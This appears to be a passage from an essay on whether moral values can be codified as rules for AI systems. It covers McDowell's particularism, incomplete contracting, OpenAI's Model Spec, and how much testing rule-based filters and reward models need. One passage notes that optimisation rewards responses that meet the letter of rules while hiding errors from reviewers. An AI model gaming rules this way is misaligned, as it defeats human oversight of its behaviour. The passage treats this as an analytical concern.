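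McDowell finds it implausible that any mature moral outlook could be reduced to a set of rules. He argues that however thoughtfully people codified their own values, they would meet cases where applying the code mechanically seemed wrong to them. This could happen even if they hadn't changed their minds, because their values had never followed a formula that the code could capture.

Many people resist this conclusion because they assume, wrongly in McDowell's view, that consistent judgement requires a rule. He uses an example from Wittgenstein in which a pupil learns to add 2 and writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on, but after 1000 continues with 1004 and 1008. Everything the pupil wrote up to 1000 fits the correct rule, so correct behaviour can't show that a mechanism in the pupil's mind guarantees the next step. McDowell thinks people are right to be confident that pupils will continue correctly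 after 1000, but that this confidence rests on shared human responses, such as a shared sense of which things are similar. If even arithmetic depends on these responses, moral judgement can be consistent without following a formula.

This removes one reason to expect that values can be codified, but it doesn't show that they can't be. To show that, McDowell relies mainly on the claim that exceptions will always turn up, which he says should be obvious to an unprejudiced reader.

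Two of McDowell's other claims bear on the form of a rule set. One is that nobody can rank a person's concerns in advance for every situation. Someone who misses a party to comfort a friend sees that the friend's trouble matters most that evening, but on another evening a different fact might matter more. If McDowell is right, a priority vote will sometimes go wrong whatever its order. The other claim is that, for a virtuous person, a decisive reason silences competing reasons instead of outweighing them. When a situation calls for courage, a courageous person doesn't treat the danger as a reason to leave. Weighted features can't represent silencing, because every feature that is present adds its weight. The Moral Machine rules failed in much this way, by adding up penalties where most people put human life first. A decision tree can represent silencing, because one branch can leave out every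 feature that another uses.

### The reply from learning

Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, reply to this kind of scepticism about moral principles. They start with how new facts change a moral verdict. We hear that someone broke a promise and judge the action wrong. We then learn that breaking it saved a life, and judge it right. Then we learn that many more people died as a result, and judge it wrong again.

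They argue that a concept people can learn must have some pattern. People learn the word "right" from a limited number of examples and then apply it to new ones, largely in agreement with one another. They couldn't do this if right actions had nothing in common for a learner to pick up. *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (2013) examines a related argument of theirs, which begins from the platitude that a word applies to things because of how those things are. It would then be strange if the actions that a moral word applies to shared no natural feature.

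McDowell had already noted that pupils can handle new cases after seeing a few and hearing some talk about why each action was the thing to do. Assuming that they follow a hidden formula makes this no less remarkable, because they would have to guess the formula from the same few cases. He proposes instead that the teaching refines sensitivities that people already share.

People may well learn through shared sensitivities, but if those sensitivities lead them to sort new cases in the same way, they must be responding to some pattern in those cases. It doesn't follow that somebody could write the pattern down in a form people can read. For Thrun's robot arm, geometry fixed an exact boundary between safe and unsafe positions, yet 10,000 rules still left part of the space uncovered. A reward model that matched people's considered judgements on every new case would be strong evidence of a pattern.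 Its weights would be a formula of a sort, but nobody could use those billions of numbers as a rule set.

The doubt is therefore about how much of the pattern fits into a readable list. Väyrynen argues in *Shapelessness in Context* that general factors not specific to value can explain why evaluative terms are so hard to match with non-evaluative descriptions. If so, "kind" may be hard to define for much the same reasons as many ordinary words, and attempts to codify it may be more or less successful.

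A developer could estimate how codifiable a particular domain is. Suppose someone works through 2,000 randomly chosen cases and adds an exception whenever the rules give a verdict that strikes people as wrong. They end up with 40 exceptions, 12 of which have applied to only one case each. By an estimate that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, the chance that the next case will need an exception nobody has written is about 12 / 2,000 = 0.6%. If this figure keeps falling towards zero as more cases are checked, the domain is codifiable for practical purposes. If it levels off above zero, McDowell is right about that domain, though not necessarily about values in general. The estimate covers only cases from the same source, and a rate of 0.6% could still be far too high if the missing exceptions are for cases where a wrong verdict would do serious harm.

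McDowell allows that general statements and examples can convey an outlook, but only roughly, and only to a listener who catches on and can continue from them. A capable language model applying a constitution is more like that listener than like someone deriving a proof, so the argument against codes is strongest against rules that are executed mechanically. A good reader may fill the gaps in a constitution well, but then the text alone isn't an adequate specification of values.

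### Rules with a procedure for the gaps

On the fourth view, the rules can be incomplete so long as something sensible happens when they run out. Contracts work like this. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare the reward that a designer gives an AI system with the contract between an employer and a worker. A complete contract would state what the worker receives for every action in every possible state of the world, and would align the two parties perfectly. Economists and lawyers have long recognised that such a contract is usually impossible to write. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that designers should expect errors in a reward as a matter of course. Most of the reasons they give have a counterpart in extracted rules:

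| Why a contract has gaps | Counterpart in an extracted rule set |
|---|---|
| The parties can't foresee every circumstance | The preference pairs contain no comparison of that kind |
| Writing more terms would cost too much | The developer limits the number of rules to keep them readable |
| A court couldn't verify whether a condition held | The executor can't reliably tell whether a condition holds |
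| The parties expect to renegotiate when they know more | The developer plans to revise the rules after seeing them in use |
| A court with better information can decide later | A reviewer decides the cases that the rules leave open |

The last two are reasons for leaving gaps on purpose. Someone who will know more later may decide better than a rule written today.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. Neither party means it to require delivery after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or payment for rotten peas, even though the contract doesn't state these exceptions. Human contracts still work because law and custom supply the missing terms. A rule set lacks such terms unless its executor supplies them, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research on AI systems that could do this.

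The pea contract also shows why coverage is a poor test for gaps. After the hurricane, the delivery term still applies as written, and the gap is an exception that nobody stated. Similarly, an executor can mark a principle as relevant and follow it in a case the people who wrote it would have excluded. A system that asks for help only when no rule applies will miss these cases.

How much a procedure helps depends on how many of the errors it catches. Suppose the rules would give the wrong verdict on 200 of 10,000 cases. The system sends 500 doubtful cases to human reviewers, including 150 of those 200, and the reviewers get 5% of the 500 wrong. That leaves 25 errors by the reviewers and 50 in cases nobody reviewed, so the error rate falls from 2% to 0.75%. Perfect reviewers would lower it only to 0.5%. To get below that, the system has to flag more of the cases its rules get wrong.

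Optimisation makes errors harder to catch because it rewards responses that satisfy the letter of the rules without raising any doubt. The share of errors that reach a reviewer may therefore fall as training continues.

### How the Model Spec handles the unexpected

People wrote OpenAI's Model Spec rather than extracting it from a model, but it has the same problem with unforeseen cases. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announces the version of 29 October 2026, states that the aim is good judgement where instructions don't explicitly cover a situation, within the limits of human intent and oversight. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI has retired most of the detailed guidance on style and organised the rest around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency,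 human agency, and care. A chain of command determines which instructions apply and how to resolve conflicts between them. A new subsection explains how to use context, such as earlier conversations, as evidence of what people want.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the Spec's main passage on unforeseen cases. The passage rejects both following instructions only literally, which fails in cases nobody fully anticipated, and privately deciding what someone "really" wants, which replaces that person's judgement with the model's. Instead, the model should consider how a user might respond to relevant information or more time to think, raise the point, and leave the decision to the user. If someone asks for help with an angry email, the model can mention that they might regret sending it, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of regret as a decision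 not to send. Mowshowitz summarises the rest as saying that the model should follow both the letter and the spirit of instructions, and seek clarification or offer a safer alternative when needed. The same approach applies to instructions from developers and from OpenAI, including the Spec itself.

This resembles contract renegotiation more than a court ruling, because the open question goes back to the person who gave the instruction. It suits a conversation, where there is somebody to ask. Asking is usually impractical for a filter that handles a million messages a day or a reward that scores responses during training. Rules for those uses need a default chosen in advance, such as holding a doubtful message for review or leaving a doubtful response out of training.

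A written procedure doesn't guarantee the behaviour it describes. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec, according to Newsroom America. In evaluations that predate the October version, OpenAI reported overall compliance in the mid-to-high 80s for its later GPT-5 models. Zhang and colleagues found that leading models often disagreed about what complied with an earlier Spec. Mowshowitz objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. The objection matters more if McDowell is right that people pass on an outlook largely through examples.

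Developers can test a procedure for handling gaps in the rules by deleting each rule in turn and running the system on the cases that rule used to decide. They could then count how often the system reaches the same verdict, asks for help, or confidently gets the answer wrong. The counts across all the rules would give an error rate for the procedure. That rate is probably too low, since the deleted rules cover situations that somebody foresaw.

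### What each use requires

Some of the demands on a rule set follow from its use by logic or arithmetic, while others depend on a decision that no measurement can make:

| Use | Derived from the use | A matter of judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Fidelity on held-out cases from the source described, and completeness with its baseline stated | How much a useful description can leave out |
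| Audit | To report a fault, edits showing that the model responds to the feature. To report that a fault is rarer than p, about 3 / p clean tests | Which faults to look for, and how rare is rare enough |
| Filtering | For each kind of error, a rate within the relevant cases of at most L / (c × w) | The costs, the tolerable loss, and the default for doubtful cases |
| Training target | The filtering limits divided by C, new tests on the trained system's own responses, and scores that vary enough to learn from | How far to optimise, and who judges the results |
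| Sole specification | All the evidence for a training target, evidence from outside the source that its standards are acceptable, and an error rate for the gap procedure | Whose approval counts, how to treat lasting disagreement, and whether anyone can overrule the rules |

In the formulas, L is the tolerable loss per case, c is the loss from an error, and w is the share of cases in which that error can occur. If several kinds of error are possible, L must be divided among them. C is the largest factor by which optimisation can multiply the frequency of any case.

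An auditor needs far less evidence to report a fault than to rule one out. To state that the model rewards toxic answers in fewer than one in 1,000 relevant cases, the auditor needs about 3,000 tests in which it never does so. These have to be tests of the model itself, because the absence of a rule from an incomplete list proves very little.

Rules need far more testing if they are used to train a model than if they only filter its responses. For the dose questions, a filter needed about 750 clean tests. If the rules choose the best of 16 responses, each bad response can become up to 16 times as common, so the same guarantee takes about 12,000 clean tests. Training may put no finite limit on this increase (C), and developers then have to keep testing as the system changes.

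The derived figures also depend on the judgements behind them. Someone who thinks a wrong dose is ten times as bad as the example assumes would require 7,500 tests for the filter and 120,000 for the choice among 16 responses. Two people who disagree about whether the rules are ready can therefore check whether they disagree about the evidence or about how bad a wrong dose would be.
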